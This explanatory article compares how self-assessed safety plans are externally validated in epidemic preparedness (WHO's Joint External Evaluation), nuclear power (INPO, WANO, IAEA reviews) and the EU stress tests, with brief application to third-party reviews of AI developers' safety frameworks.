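# Peer Review and On-Site Validation of Self-Assessed Safety Plans

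## What it means to check a safety self-assessment from outside

In several fields where one failure can harm a great many people, organisations assess their own safety against a common standard and then let a team of outsiders test that assessment. Cameroon did this with its defences against epidemics in 2017. Forty-five national experts, from ministries including livestock and defence, spent six months scoring the country on 48 indicators, on a scale from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). Twelve specialists from the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and other governments then visited for five days in September. They read Cameroon's file, questioned the national experts, visited some of the agencies and agreed a final score for each indicator with their hosts. *Assessing countries capacity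 for public health emergencies preparedness and response* (Fossouo, Mouiche and colleagues, 2020) reports that 35 of the 48 scores stayed the same, 11 went down and two went up.

In Cameroon, the self-assessment and the external evaluation gave the same score on 35 of 48 indicators, whereas in Uganda the two sets of scores differed on about half. Fossouo and colleagues credit the Cameroonian team with a careful self-assessment. They may be right, but several of them had conducted the evaluation themselves, and the visitors reached their scores by consensus with the national experts. Either an honest self-assessment or undemanding visitors could produce such close agreement, and the scores alone cannot show which did. Almost every review of this kind has the same problem.

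The *host* is whoever is under review, such as a power station, a hospital, a country or a company. Its *self-assessment* is its own written judgement of how well it meets a safety standard, with the evidence attached. The standard consists of *criteria*, written statements of good performance that host and reviewers both use. *Validation* means testing the claims in the self-assessment against documents, interviews, observation and exercises. Anyone from outside the host who does this is an *external reviewer*, and a *peer reviewer* is an external reviewer who does the same kind of work at a comparable organisation. Most teams include both peers and other external reviewers. When Papua New Guinea went through its first evaluation in August 2026, the visitors named in WHO's *Many hands, one goal* (2026) included peers from Tonga's health ministry and other external reviewers from the Asian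 Development Bank.

### The review cycle

Cameroon's evaluation followed a sequence used, with local changes, wherever this kind of review exists. Somebody writes the criteria, and the host assesses itself against them. Reviewers visit, validate the self-assessment and record *findings*, which are gaps between the criteria and the host's practice that the host must respond to. They usually also give a *rating*, which is a score or category that sums up their judgement. The host draws up a plan to correct the findings, and reviewers later return on a *follow-up visit* to check whether the host has corrected them.

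In epidemic preparedness, this cycle is called the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security* counts 56 indicators in the current edition of the JEE criteria, from June 2022, across 19 technical areas that range from immunisation to food safety. WHO's *International Health Regulation (IHR) Joint External Evaluation (JEE) Country Implementation Guide* (2017) allows three months or more for the self-assessment, which must reach the visitors before they travel. The visit produces the scores and three to five priority actions in each area, which the country works into a national action plan. WHO recommends a new evaluation every four to five years, partly to measure progress on the gaps found in the last one. Reviewers return to nuclear operators sooner, as the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has moved towards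 a review every four years with a follow-up after two.

The importance of each step varies between programs. A JEE team starts from a long report that the country has written for the evaluation. Reviewers of American nuclear plants receive performance data continuously before they arrive, so they depend less on any one document from the host. Both kinds of review need the later steps, because the host can treat a finding as advice if nobody returns to ask about it.

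### The regimes

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit body that the US nuclear industry set up in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO says in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that its teams visit each plant about every two years, and that the industry expects them to provide a confidential report and an overall numerical mark.

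WANO does similar work worldwide through four regional centres, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta. WANO also reviews company headquarters, reasoning that decisions made there affect safety at every plant the company owns.

The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is voluntary. It measures whether a country has the capacities to prevent, detect and respond to public health emergencies required by the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among states. The mission to Papua New Guinea was the 196th since 2016, and according to WHO, 130 member states have taken part.

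Private bodies accredit American hospitals, and the best known is the Joint Commission. Its surveyors arrive unannounced at least once every three years and compare what they see with the Commission's standards. A hospital that passes can treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, without a separate routine state inspection.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In its mutual evaluations, officials from other countries judge whether a country has the laws the standards require and whether those laws work in practice. A poor result can put the country on a public list.

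### Why join a self-assessment to a visit

The people who run a hazardous operation know things about it that nobody else does. A maintenance supervisor knows which alarm the night shift no longer takes seriously, and a visitor can't learn that from an organisation chart. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap in AI companies, where the staff who carry out safety measures know more about them than customers, governments, the public and even the company's own board and senior management. A self-assessment that involves the right staff is an easy way to record this knowledge.

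The host also has reasons to overrate itself. For years after the International Health Regulations took effect in 2007, governments reported on their own capacities. In 2015, when Ebola threatened to spread beyond Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, WHO's regional offices sent teams to check those capacities on site. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) gives the results for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. Of the countries assessed there, 84% had reported contingency plans for health emergencies at their ports, airports and land crossings, but the teams found such plans in 30%. All the countries had reported a committee that brought the relevant ministries together, and the teams found one in 25%.

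These gaps are large, even after some discounting. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the annual questionnaire and the Ebola checklist served different purposes, so part of the difference may come from asking different questions. Several of them also worked for the agencies that built the JEE. Still, whether a committee exists is a yes-or-no question, and it is hard to see how a change of questionnaire could turn 100% into 25%. A WHO review committee had already recommended in November 2014 that countries move from self-evaluation alone to a combination of self-evaluation, peer review and voluntary external evaluation, and the Ebola missions provided a concrete reason to do so.

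More recent figures are less dramatic. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* compares 1,445 pairs of scores from 93 states between 2016 and 2023. Each pair matches a state's annual self-report with its JEE score from the same year. The self-reports were higher overall, but in the 2022–2023 editions of the two tools, 25 of the 28 matched indicators showed no significant difference on average. Countries may have become more candid, or visitors may now rely more on the score the host has already given, which would be the Cameroon problem on a larger scale.

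Outsiders have less reason to flatter the host country, but they see very little of it. A standard JEE visit gives four days to discussion and one to site visits, so the evaluators discuss nearly five technical areas a day. *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity* (Guyo, Berta and colleagues, 2022) records visits to one airport and one border crossing in South Sudan in 2017. Nine outsiders, some from Nigeria and Tanzania, had to judge a country in civil conflict from those visits and a week of talks.

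The visitors therefore need the self-assessment to guide their visit. Bell and colleagues warn that if it is thin or late, the visitors may be unable to judge the host accurately, or even to give it credit for what it does well. But because the host decides what goes into the file, it also partly decides where the visitors will look. Interviews reduce this influence a little. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to their own management. A self-assessment and a visit together are worst at finding weaknesses that the host has never noticed and the visitors have no time to look for.

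### Inspection, audit and product testing

Government inspectors check compliance with the law. The NRC, for example, inspects nuclear plants against federal standards in specific areas, while INPO judges them more broadly, against standards of excellence that often exceed federal requirements. INPO cannot fine a plant or withdraw its licence, but it accepts a duty to make sure that the NRC learns of any breach of federal regulations that the plant's owner has failed to report.

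WHO draws the distinction more sharply. It states in its guide that the JEE "is not an audit or an inspection" and assumes that a country that volunteers wants a valid result. This assumption matters because governments can volunteer for different reasons. One may want to learn where it is weak, while another may volunteer because donors like to see a score before they pay for anything. The second may care more about having a score than about whether it is accurate.

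The word "audit" suggests something closer to checking company accounts. Homewood and colleagues reserve "compliance audit" for checks on legal obligations and "review" for checks on standards that are usually voluntary, often ones an organisation has imposed on itself. They say audits also tend to be more formal and to give a higher level of assurance. An auditor of accounts can trace a payment to an invoice and a bank statement, but a JEE reviewer works with descriptions of each level of capacity, most of which WHO itself calls qualitative. Two competent reviewers could read the same evidence and give different scores, one a 2 and the other a 3.

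Product testing also differs from this kind of review. An engineer who puts a valve under pressure, or a researcher who probes an AI model for dangerous abilities, learns about that valve or that model. A reviewer examines the organisation around it, including who decides, who can object, and what happens after a bad test result. A reactor can run perfectly all week while the maintenance backlog grows. Reviews do borrow from testing. INPO's teams, for example, watch control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies, but they do this to assess the crews' performance.

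### Compliance and adequacy

A reviewer can check a safety plan in two ways. A *compliance review* checks whether the host follows its own plan, while an *adequacy review* checks whether following the plan would keep risk acceptably low. Homewood and colleagues draw this distinction for AI companies, where two kinds of document matter most. A *safety framework* is an AI developer's published plan for identifying severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, and for deciding what safeguards they require. A *risk report* is the developer's own written case about how much risk its current models pose, and is the field's closest equivalent to a self-assessment.

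Suppose a framework requires a developer to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen, and to add safeguards if the model scores above some threshold. A compliance reviewer would look for the test records, check their dates against the release date, and ask who approved the result. The records could all be in order even if the test was too weak to detect a dangerous model or the threshold was too high. Finding these flaws takes an adequacy review by someone who knows about pathogens. A developer can also pass a compliance review more easily by promising less in its plan.

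The older regimes partly avoid this problem because their criteria are common to the whole field. A country cannot improve its JEE score by setting itself a modest goal, and a nuclear plant cannot define excellence for itself. Measuring a host against shared criteria therefore goes further than checking whether it keeps its own promises. But it is still not a full adequacy review, because the reviewers assume that a host that meets the criteria will be safe enough.

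WHO's *Joint External Evaluation of IHR Core Capacities of Canada* (2019) is unusually frank about this limit. It says that documents and face-to-face discussions allow a JEE to gauge only whether institutional arrangements are conducive to effective action. The team that evaluated Canada in June 2018 had extensive documentation, and its appraisal agreed with what Canada had been reporting about itself since 2011. The report nevertheless concludes that Canada could apply and comply with all the provisions of the Regulations. On the evidence it describes, the team could vouch for Canada's arrangements but had not seen them cope with an outbreak.

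## The standard and the self-assessment

A host assesses itself against criteria written by its industry or an international body, and the wording of those criteria determines much of what reviewers can later find. INPO and WANO publish theirs jointly as the Performance Objectives and Criteria. In its chapter of the NRC's national report, INPO divides a station's performance into 15 functional and cross-functional areas. Functional areas each cover one kind of work, such as maintenance or radiation protection, while cross-functional areas, such as the company's independent oversight, concern the whole organisation.

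INPO writes these criteria with its members, and they go beyond the legal minimum. It does not adjust them for any one company's contracts or labour agreements, and it expects the owner to remove such obstacles. INPO also adds to the standard in response to industry-wide problems. For example, after an adverse trend in significant engineering events, it issued a report in 2014 whose recommendations became standards for its members.

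WANO's *Performance Objectives Factsheet* (2023) lists 50 objectives, seven of them for company headquarters. Each objective describes a result and has more detailed criteria, which the public factsheet leaves out. For instance, chemistry staff must "maintain proper chemistry conditions during all phases of plant operations". A chemist would need the criteria, and probably some experience of other plants, to say what counts as proper. WANO does not require a plant to meet every criterion to achieve excellence in an area. This flexibility suits a standard that covers every type of reactor, but someone has to decide which unmet criteria matter.

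WANO wants plants to use the objectives for all their internal self-assessments, whether or not a review is coming, so nuclear self-assessment is partly routine. WANO's *Key initiatives for 2020* gives members the same advice about the revised edition, which its regional centres phased in during the first half of that year.

### Scoring a country from 1 to 5

WHO raised the number of indicators in its *Joint external evaluation tool* from 49 to 56 in the third edition (2022), after reviewing the lessons of COVID-19. Each indicator has five levels, and each level has a general meaning as well as text specific to the indicator. The first indicator is whether a country has the laws it needs to carry out the International Health Regulations.

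| Score | General meaning | Requirement for legal instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no capacity | Attributes not in place | No mapping of the relevant laws |
| 2, limited | Some attributes achieved, others begun | A map of the relevant laws, national and regional |
| 3, developed | Attributes in place, but no assurance that they will last | Also an assessment of the laws, a review of gaps in the health sector, and new or revised laws where necessary |
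| 4, demonstrated | Attributes in place and sustainable for a few years, with secure funding | The same for all sectors and levels of government |
| 5, sustainable | All attributes working, and the country helps at least one other | Also regular tracking of the laws, with improvements after real events and exercises |

Cameroon's 2017 evaluation shows how a score follows from evidence. Fossouo and colleagues report that the country lacked the capacity to analyse its legislation under the Regulations systematically across sectors. Its median score for legislation, policy and financing was 1. The evaluators used the first edition, which was worded differently, but the current text would probably lead to the same result. An evaluator would ask the government's legal advisers for a mapping report, and without one the country stays at level 1.

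If Cameroon then commissioned such a map, it could claim a 2. To claim a 3, it would also have to show an assessment of how well the laws work, a list of gaps in the health sector, and the new or amended laws that fill them. If it had studied every sector but amended only its health laws, it would stay at 3, because WHO lets a country advance to a level only when it has all of that level's attributes.

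The indicator measures whether a country has mapped its laws more directly than it measures the laws themselves. WHO defines mapping as a survey that does not evaluate whether laws are effective. A country with poor emergency laws and a thorough map of them would score 2, while one with excellent laws and no map would score 1. The criteria for the top score are also unclear. In general, a 5 requires a country to support at least one other, but the specific text for legal instruments does not mention this, so two honest teams could disagree about whether a country that supports no others deserves a 5.

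Other regimes are more lenient about partly met criteria. In peer reviews of nuclear risk calculations, reviewers record each lapse but declare a requirement unmet only if most of the evidence shows that the plant has failed it. This seems better for encouraging candor, since a host can admit to an isolated gap without losing the grade. Under WHO's rule, a country loses a whole point for one missing attribute, which gives it a reason to describe a half-finished attribute as finished.

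Changes to the criteria also make it harder to compare results over time. WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025) describes Laos's second evaluation, which used the third edition. A country evaluated again after five years may face new indicators, so a change in its scores may not reflect a change in its capacities.

### Criteria that a reviewer can check

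The NRC illustrates two ways of writing a requirement using emergency diesel generators, which provide backup power when a plant loses its normal electricity supply. A prescriptive rule would specify which maintenance, tests and inspections the operator must carry out, and at what intervals. A performance-based rule would set a target, such as 95% reliability, and leave the operator largely free to decide how to reach it.

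A reviewer can check either the prescriptive rule or the performance target. The maintenance log is enough to check the rule, but a plant could follow every step and still have unreliable diesels. The target addresses reliability more directly, but checking it takes more data. If starts are independent, a diesel with exactly 95% reliability has about a 36% chance of starting 20 times in a row. The run must reach 59 starts before a diesel with 95% reliability or less would have under a 5% chance of producing it.

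WANO's objective for equipment performance is "high levels of reliability" in equipment that supports nuclear safety. Without the criteria under that objective, the host would have almost complete discretion over how to meet it. A plant manager could call 90% high, and a reviewer could object only by pointing to what other plants achieve. INPO and WANO reviewers can do this because they see many plants. The objection would be much weaker in a field with few hosts and little shared data. An AI developer that writes its own safety framework also chooses how much discretion to leave itself.

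A criterion can be easy to check but undemanding, as with WHO's indicator on gender gaps in emergency preparedness. A country reaches level 4 if it has a funded plan, under way and with monitoring in place, to address these gaps in at least one of the capacities that the Regulations require. Level 5 requires such plans in at least three. Evaluators should have little trouble agreeing on the number, but a country could score 4 while neglecting gender gaps in all but one capacity.

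### Preparing the document

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers nuclear operators a review called PROSPER, which examines how well an operator finds and corrects its own weaknesses. The review covers eight areas, including corrective action, lessons from other plants, coaching and self-assessment. The IAEA's *PROSPER Guidelines* (2022) describe the preparation for a review in unusual detail.

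Preparation begins about a year before the visit, when the IAEA's team leader and the operator meet to agree on the scope. The operator names a counterpart for each area, someone who knows the work and the staff, and releases that person from other duties during the mission. It may also send observers to another plant's review to learn what to expect.

The IAEA encourages the operator to assess itself thoroughly but has not required it to since the 2022 revision. An operator that does so describes, area by area, how it meets each of the IAEA's expectations. Where it falls short, it records the gap as a "self-identified issue" on the same form that the reviewers use for the problems they find. The operator can begin work on these issues before the reviewers arrive. The reviewers then examine them, add to them if necessary and treat them like any others, including at the follow-up visit.

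At least 30 days before the visit, the operator sends the reviewers an advance information package, which may include the self-assessment. The package has three to five pages on each area, with attachments on current performance, which can include the last two years' reportable events with their root causes and corrective actions. The IAEA tells operators to draw on existing procedures and routine reports and to spend little effort on editing. This also helps the reviewers, since an operator can more easily shape a new document to please them than alter two years of event records.

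The self-assessment is also useful before a reactor first runs. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025) presents it as a chance for the owner of a new unit to find its own problems before the reviewers arrive.

Countries prepare differently because no single organisation runs their defences against epidemics. Cameroon's experts held four meetings, at which they learned the process, chose a lead for each technical area and validated the score for every indicator. WHO gives such teams questions to answer and lists the evidence to attach. For the legal indicators, this includes laws, mapping reports, budgets and reports from civil society organisations. WHO requires documentable evidence for every response, but only four of the 13 technical questions on legal instruments include an explicit instruction to show it.

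Someone inside the host should challenge the draft before it leaves. In Cameroon, other ministries presumably did this at the validation meetings, since Fossouo and colleagues describe no separate group assigned to dispute the scores. Nuclear operators have a permanent function for this. WANO's *Independent Oversight* describes staff who give senior leaders, up to the board, an independent assessment of safety, which the company should use to challenge itself. An IAEA safety standard bars independent assessors from assessing areas that their own line managers run. WANO expects oversight at headquarters to compare the company's stations with the rest of the industry, which makes it harder for the company to measure itself only against its own past.

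### How far reviewers may rely on it

The clearest rules on this come from reviews of probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). A PRA estimates how often a reactor would suffer different accidents and their consequences, using models of equipment failure, human error, fire, flood and earthquake. It involves far more modelling choices than a visiting team can check, so the team has to review a sample of them.

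The Nuclear Energy Institute, the association that represents the US nuclear industry, submitted its guidance for advanced reactors, *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020), to the NRC for endorsement in June 2020. Under this guidance, an operator should finish its self-assessment before asking for a review. The technical standard consists of many individual requirements, most of them with more than one grade of achievement. The operator prepares what the Institute calls a road map, stating which grade it has reached for each requirement under review and why, and citing the document and section that prove it.

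Reviewers normally start from the operator's entry for each requirement, but they must read the underlying documents closely enough to reach their own judgement. They can ask for any other document they consider relevant. The operator cannot withhold a document for being proprietary, but may show it only on site or on dedicated computers. If the documentation is too poor for the reviewers to assess some part of the PRA, they can record a finding against that part as well as against the documentation. The team leader can postpone the on-site session or cancel the review if the information sent beforehand is inadequate.

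These rules prevent the reviewers from simply adopting the operator's grade, but a team may still rely on an earlier peer review for parts of the PRA that use the same models. Where the operator confirms that it followed a process that earlier reviewers examined, the Institute recommends only a limited further check. If that confirmation is mistaken, the error is in the part that the reviewers check least. The IAEA's reviewers use the self-assessment, where there is one, to decide which topics need more depth. An entry in which the host admits doubt will probably attract more questions than a confident, well-referenced one, though either could contain the serious mistake.

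### How self-assessments go wrong

Vague criteria cause disagreement even when everyone is honest. Under WHO's financing indicator, a country moves from 3 to 4 partly on whether its budget is sufficient, predictable, flexible and timely, but the indicator gives no figure for any of these terms. A finance ministry and the head of a public laboratory could disagree about all four for the same budget.

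Another common fault is scoring documents instead of performance. For legal instruments, a country can reach level 4 with reports and revised laws, and only level 5 depends on what happened in real emergencies and exercises. Requiring documentary evidence can make this worse, because plans are easier to attach than proof that they work. The IAEA tries to correct for this by having reviewers compare the host's documents with what staff say in interviews and what the reviewers see them do.

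Self-assessments can be too optimistic when a criterion depends on unfinished work or future events. WHO's general definition of level 2 accepts some attributes that a country has only begun to develop, and level 4 calls for secure funding. A ministry that expects money next year may be tempted to count it already. The visiting reviewers in Cameroon mostly lowered the scores they changed, as one would expect if the self-assessment was optimistic, but 13 changes in one country are weak evidence.

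Omissions are harder to detect, because a self-assessment mostly covers what is in the criteria. Before the 2022 edition, the JEE had no separate indicator for finding extra health workers in an emergency, or for mass vaccination during an epidemic. A country weak in both could have completed its self-assessment honestly without reporting either weakness. WHO added these indicators in the revision that followed COVID-19, which suggests that those who write standards also learn from failures they had not asked about.

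A host may also leave out something it knows. Asking more questions won't do much about that. Records that the host cannot easily select are a better defence. Reviewers can compare the narrative with a complete list of reportable events, which will include some the host would rather not discuss. The Nuclear Energy Institute's approach to poor documentation also helps, because an operator that leaves a gap in its files risks a finding.

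### Self-reporting before 2016

States had until 2012 to build the capacities that the International Health Regulations require, and could get two more years by presenting an action plan. They reported their own progress each year. Fossouo and colleagues report that only about 30% of states had met the requirements in 2014.

Self-reporting had thus failed to bring most countries up to the standard even before the Ebola missions found that many reports were also wrong. More accurate reports would not have given a country a missing laboratory, but donors and neighbouring countries would have known that it lacked one. The committee that reviewed how the Regulations had worked during the Ebola epidemic repeated the earlier committee's advice that WHO introduce and promote external assessment.

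WHO built the JEE partly from existing tools, including a scheme for evaluating national veterinary services, and published the first edition in February 2016. Tanzania had the first evaluation that same month. By April 2022, all 47 countries in WHO's African region had completed an evaluation, according to *Implementing Joint External Evaluations of the International Health Regulations (2005) capacities*.

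WHO kept the annual self-report, which is still compulsory, and says that the JEE can serve to validate it.

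## The visit, the rating and the return visit

An American nuclear plant hosts a full review every four years and a smaller one halfway between. INPO runs both and conducts the full one as a WANO peer review. Its staff read the plant's data all year, so a team arrives with some idea of where the problems might be.

### Before the team arrives

INPO describes this monitoring in its chapter of the NRC's national report. Plants send in routine operating data every month. They also report individual events, and must send a first account of the most urgent ones within six working days. Each continuum leader, an INPO employee, follows about six plants, while specialists look for trends in their own fields. Twice a quarter, each plant's managers receive a summary of INPO's view of their performance.

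INPO began this in 2014, after finding that plants could get worse soon after a visit. According to WANO (2017), nearly a dozen plants on average had declined within a few years of an evaluation. WANO doesn't say what period the average covers, so the figure is imprecise, but a dozen would be a large share of the about 60 plant sites in the United States at the time.

Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporozhie plant, took part in his first WANO review in 2013 and described the process in Nuclear Engineering International. About six months before a review, a plant sends the reviewers its self-assessment results, organisation charts, performance indicators, test schedules and analyses of past events. The team leader and a few colleagues also make a preliminary visit.

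INPO also does some of its observation early, sending observers during outages, when a plant shuts down for refuelling and maintenance, or at other busy times. A plant that copes well in a quiet week may cut corners when the same staff have hundreds of jobs to do.

### Ten working days on site

A full review team has about 18 to 25 people and stays for at least ten long working days. It first tours the plant in groups, looking for anything that might point to a wider problem. Two reviewers then cover each area, often working separately to see more. They interview staff, check documents and watch people work, and they base their conclusions mainly on the work they observe. The plant gives each reviewer a counterpart, who answers most of the questions.

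The reviewers also watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. At the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, an INPO team evaluated the operators this way and raised no new areas of concern, according to the Utilities Service Alliance. This part of the review comes closest to testing whether the plant's emergency plans would work, because a crew can lose its place in a procedure that a reviewer found nothing wrong with on paper.

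The team meets every day to challenge its draft findings. According to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), the reviewers ask "so what" about each observation. Suppose a reviewer has seen a technician sign for a valve check without reading the gauge. The other reviewers would want to know whether this was one careless moment or a habit, and what could follow from it. If they have noticed similar shortcuts in the chemistry laboratory and the control room, the team may group them all into one finding about how supervisors check work. INPO and WANO call such a finding an "area for improvement". It has to include supporting facts, the actual or possible consequences, and credible causes.

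The question gets rid of trivial complaints. It also protects the host against reviewers who mistake their own plant's habits for good practice, which Wahlström and colleagues say has happened. But they add that it can be very hard to prove that an observation threatens safety, so a team that demands proof may dismiss an early warning. As a partial remedy, INPO's teams often pass on their more intuitive worries to the company's chief executive in person, in addition to the formal findings.

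The host checks the facts during the review. Counterparts can correct an observation the day after the team makes it, and the team briefs senior managers before it leaves. Kovynev describes the aim of this final briefing as agreement on the facts and an understanding of the conclusions, so managers can accept the facts but still reject a conclusion.

### The exit meeting and the rating

The review ends with an exit meeting, where the team presents its main findings directly to the chief executive of the company that owns the plant. A site manager can fix a bad procedure, but may need the chief executive to pay for new equipment or replace a senior colleague. WANO's regional staff separately check the quality of the findings.

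INPO rates the plant as a whole from 1 to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the rating to a 1983 workshop for chief executives, for which INPO had prepared a set of indicators on each plant, including an assessment of overall performance. INPO's board then approved giving each chief executive such an assessment privately after every evaluation, and the assessment eventually became a number. A 1 means excellent, while a 5 means the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced. INPO associates the top two grades with strong leadership, self-criticism and exceptionally reliable equipment. At plants with a 3 or 4, it may find weak day-to-day operations, broad equipment problems and leaders who set low standards.

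A union notice by Bradshaw (2021) gives a rare view of one result. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks at Nine Mile Point, in New York State, and reported five strengths and two areas for improvement. The plant was rated 2 at the time, and its staff hoped for a 1. Bradshaw describes the scale as running from 1 to 4, perhaps because the staff had never heard of a plant receiving a 5. INPO had written in 2007 that none had received one for over a decade.

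The ratings are hard to compare across decades. In 2007 INPO reported that the number of plants graded 1 or 2 had stayed fairly constant while its standards rose, so a 2 had become harder to earn. It now reports that far fewer plants fall into the lower grades. WANO also gives plants a confidential number, but Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes it as a measure of safety relative to the rest of the world's nuclear industry. A plant could therefore keep a good rating while the whole industry got worse.

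A single number also leaves out a lot, so INPO's managers summarise the plant's performance in each of 13 areas and forecast how it will change over the next six months. The chief executive of a plant graded 2 can then see whether maintenance, for example, is about to lower the grade.

### Monitoring categories and the two-year visit

Since 2021 INPO has also used categories that determine how closely it works with each plant. It plots the plant's performance against what it calls sustainability, meaning whether good performance is likely to last. It judges sustainability by results over time and by whether staff find and correct their own mistakes.

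| Category | Condition of the plant | INPO's response |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Exemplary performance, and able to find and correct its own weaknesses | Routine contact |
| Augmented Monitoring | Exemplary or strong performance, but with gaps in performance or sustainability | More contact and a detailed improvement plan, then targeted assistance if progress is poor or the gaps are large |
| Full Monitoring | Wider or deeper gaps, and generally unable to recover alone | A recovery plan with help from INPO and the industry |
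| Special Focus | Selected cases within Full Monitoring | INPO can require specific recovery actions |

In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, INPO's head of industry strategy, said that just under 70% of the stations INPO oversees, including some abroad, were in the Monitoring category, and that INPO wanted 90% there by 2030. Because INPO assigns the categories itself, this target gives it an incentive to be more lenient. INPO also aims to halve the number of consequential events, which it treats as precursors of more serious ones. That number is a better measure of progress, although it depends on plants reporting events honestly.

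A plant's performance also determines the size of its two-year visit, which INPO calls a continuum site visit. The basic team has four people: the continuum leader, a specialist in how the organisation works, the INPO representative who handles the exit meeting, and one peer from the industry. INPO sends more people to weaker plants and can enlarge the team during the visit. Even a small visit includes simulated emergencies, a rating from 1 to 5 and an exit meeting with the chief executive.

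INPO made this change partly to spare its best plants the burden of a large visit. This seems sensible, but it makes the data more important, because misleading data could put a declining plant in the wrong category, and INPO would then send its smallest team to the plant that most needed a large one. The visitors would still watch crews perform in a simulator, which gives some protection against this. WANO is introducing a similar combination of data monitoring, engagement categories and graded support for all its members.

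### What the reviews cost

INPO has an operating budget of about $110 million a year, most of it from members' dues. Roughly 305 of its about 375 staff are permanent, and most of the rest are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. It also expected plants to lend it some 650 peers for short assignments in 2025. In 2006 the industry lent it just over 600 peers, and in 2007 it had a budget of $81.6 million and about 360 staff.

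The United States has fewer than 100 operating reactors, so INPO's budget comes to more than $1 million a year for each. That figure overstates the cost of reviews, since the budget also pays for training, accreditation and INPO's work abroad, but it leaves out most of what the plants spend. A team of 18 to 25 people working for ten days puts in 180 to 250 person-days on site, and the host plant's staff have to prepare the package, answer questions and attend the daily meetings.

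### A country in about a week

A JEE team is smaller and has far more to cover. In a 2018 note, WHO's Western Pacific office recommended six to ten international members, a similar number of national experts, and a mission of five to ten days. The international members therefore contribute between 30 and 100 person-days, including travel between sites and learning the method, compared with about 180 or more for the visitors in a full review of a single nuclear plant.

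One of the note's sample agendas covers eight days. On the first three, the team meets the government, learns the scoring tool and goes through the self-assessment. The fourth is for site visits and informal discussions. Only the fifth and sixth are for formal discussion of the 19 technical areas, which leaves less than an hour per area if each day is eight hours long. The team compiles its findings on the seventh day, and on the eighth it reviews the scores with its hosts and reports to the government.

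In each area of a JEE, an international expert leads a discussion meant to produce a score for every indicator "in a collaborative manner". National officials help to choose the scores, so the host has more influence over the result than in a nuclear review. A plant manager can dispute whether a technician skipped a step, but INPO decides the rating.

The case for agreeing scores with the host is that WHO can't make a ministry act on a score, and officials will find it harder to dismiss one they helped to set. But agreement takes bargaining, and a visitor who has only an hour for food safety and no contrary evidence will probably accept the host's figure. This may partly explain why Cameroon's scores were largely unchanged.

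The host also drafts the agenda with WHO, including any site visits, which are optional. The note describes no equivalent of the nuclear simulator. WHO runs simulation exercises and reviews of real emergencies, but as separate parts of its monitoring system. An evaluator might therefore score a country's emergency operations centre without seeing it operate.

### The European stress tests

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the European Union's governments asked for a check on all its nuclear plants. The European Commission and the national regulators agreed in May to ask how plants would withstand earthquakes, floods and extreme weather, what would happen if they lost electricity or cooling, and how operators would manage a severe accident.

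Operators assessed their own plants and submitted final reports by the end of October. Each national regulator examined these and wrote a national report by the end of the year. Between January and April 2012, experts from other countries and the Commission reviewed the national reports. They first went through the documents topic by topic, then visited each country in March. Fifteen EU states, Switzerland and Ukraine took part.

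The questions went further than those in most reviews. An operator had to estimate how high the water could rise before the plant lost the equipment that cools the fuel, and say what it could do then. Showing that its flood wall met the legal requirement was not enough. In this respect the stress tests were closer to an adequacy review than the JEE or an ordinary inspection was.

The peer reviews were weaker on direct observation. Each country visit lasted a few days and included a plant, and a few more plant visits followed in September. In a country with many reactors, the visitors had to rely on the regulator's account of most of them. This was a problem because a regulator that had overlooked a flood risk for years was now reporting on how well plants would survive a flood. Review by foreign experts was a reasonable response, though they had only a few months. Countries then wrote national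 action plans, which other countries' experts discussed at a workshop in 2013.

### What return visits find

The best-documented return visits are those of the IAEA's Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme. Unlike WANO's, its reports become available after 90 days unless the host country objects. IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* (2021) describes a three-week mission by up to 16 outside reviewers and two IAEA leaders, who generally spend more than half of the review in the field. They compare the plant with the IAEA's safety standards and record their findings as recommendations, or as suggestions where there is merely room to improve.

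About 18 months later, a smaller team returns for a week. The IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* explains that its three to five members interview staff, read documents and inspect the plant, then record the host's progress on each recommendation and suggestion. Across 35 such visits between 2012 and 2018, more than 95% of findings were "resolved or in satisfactory progress", according to the IAEA.

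This figure is impressive but hard to interpret, because the IAEA does not separate resolved findings from those on which plants are making progress. The result would be 96% whether plants had resolved 90 findings out of 100 and were making progress on six, or had resolved 40 and were making progress on 56. The IAEA also runs the programme it was assessing, and its own reviewers judge what counts as satisfactory.

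Selection may also raise the figure, because hosts invite the return visit, and an operator that had not acted on the team's findings would have little reason to ask it back. By October 2021 the IAEA had carried out 211 missions and 152 follow-up visits. Many missions lacked a follow-up for other reasons, since follow-ups became standard only in 1989 and some recent missions were not yet due for one.

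Individual results are fairly similar. At Barakah, in the United Arab Emirates, a follow-up team concluded that the plant had resolved every finding from 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds operational safety enhanced at UAE plant*. At the headquarters of Russia's nuclear operator, the returning team found significant progress but left two findings from 2018 open, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosenergoatom improves operational safety, says IAEA*. One concerned preventing severe injuries and deaths, and the other concerned the company's guidelines for managing severe accidents. Both needed sustained work across many plants, which is harder to finish in the time available than introducing a new procedure at one plant.

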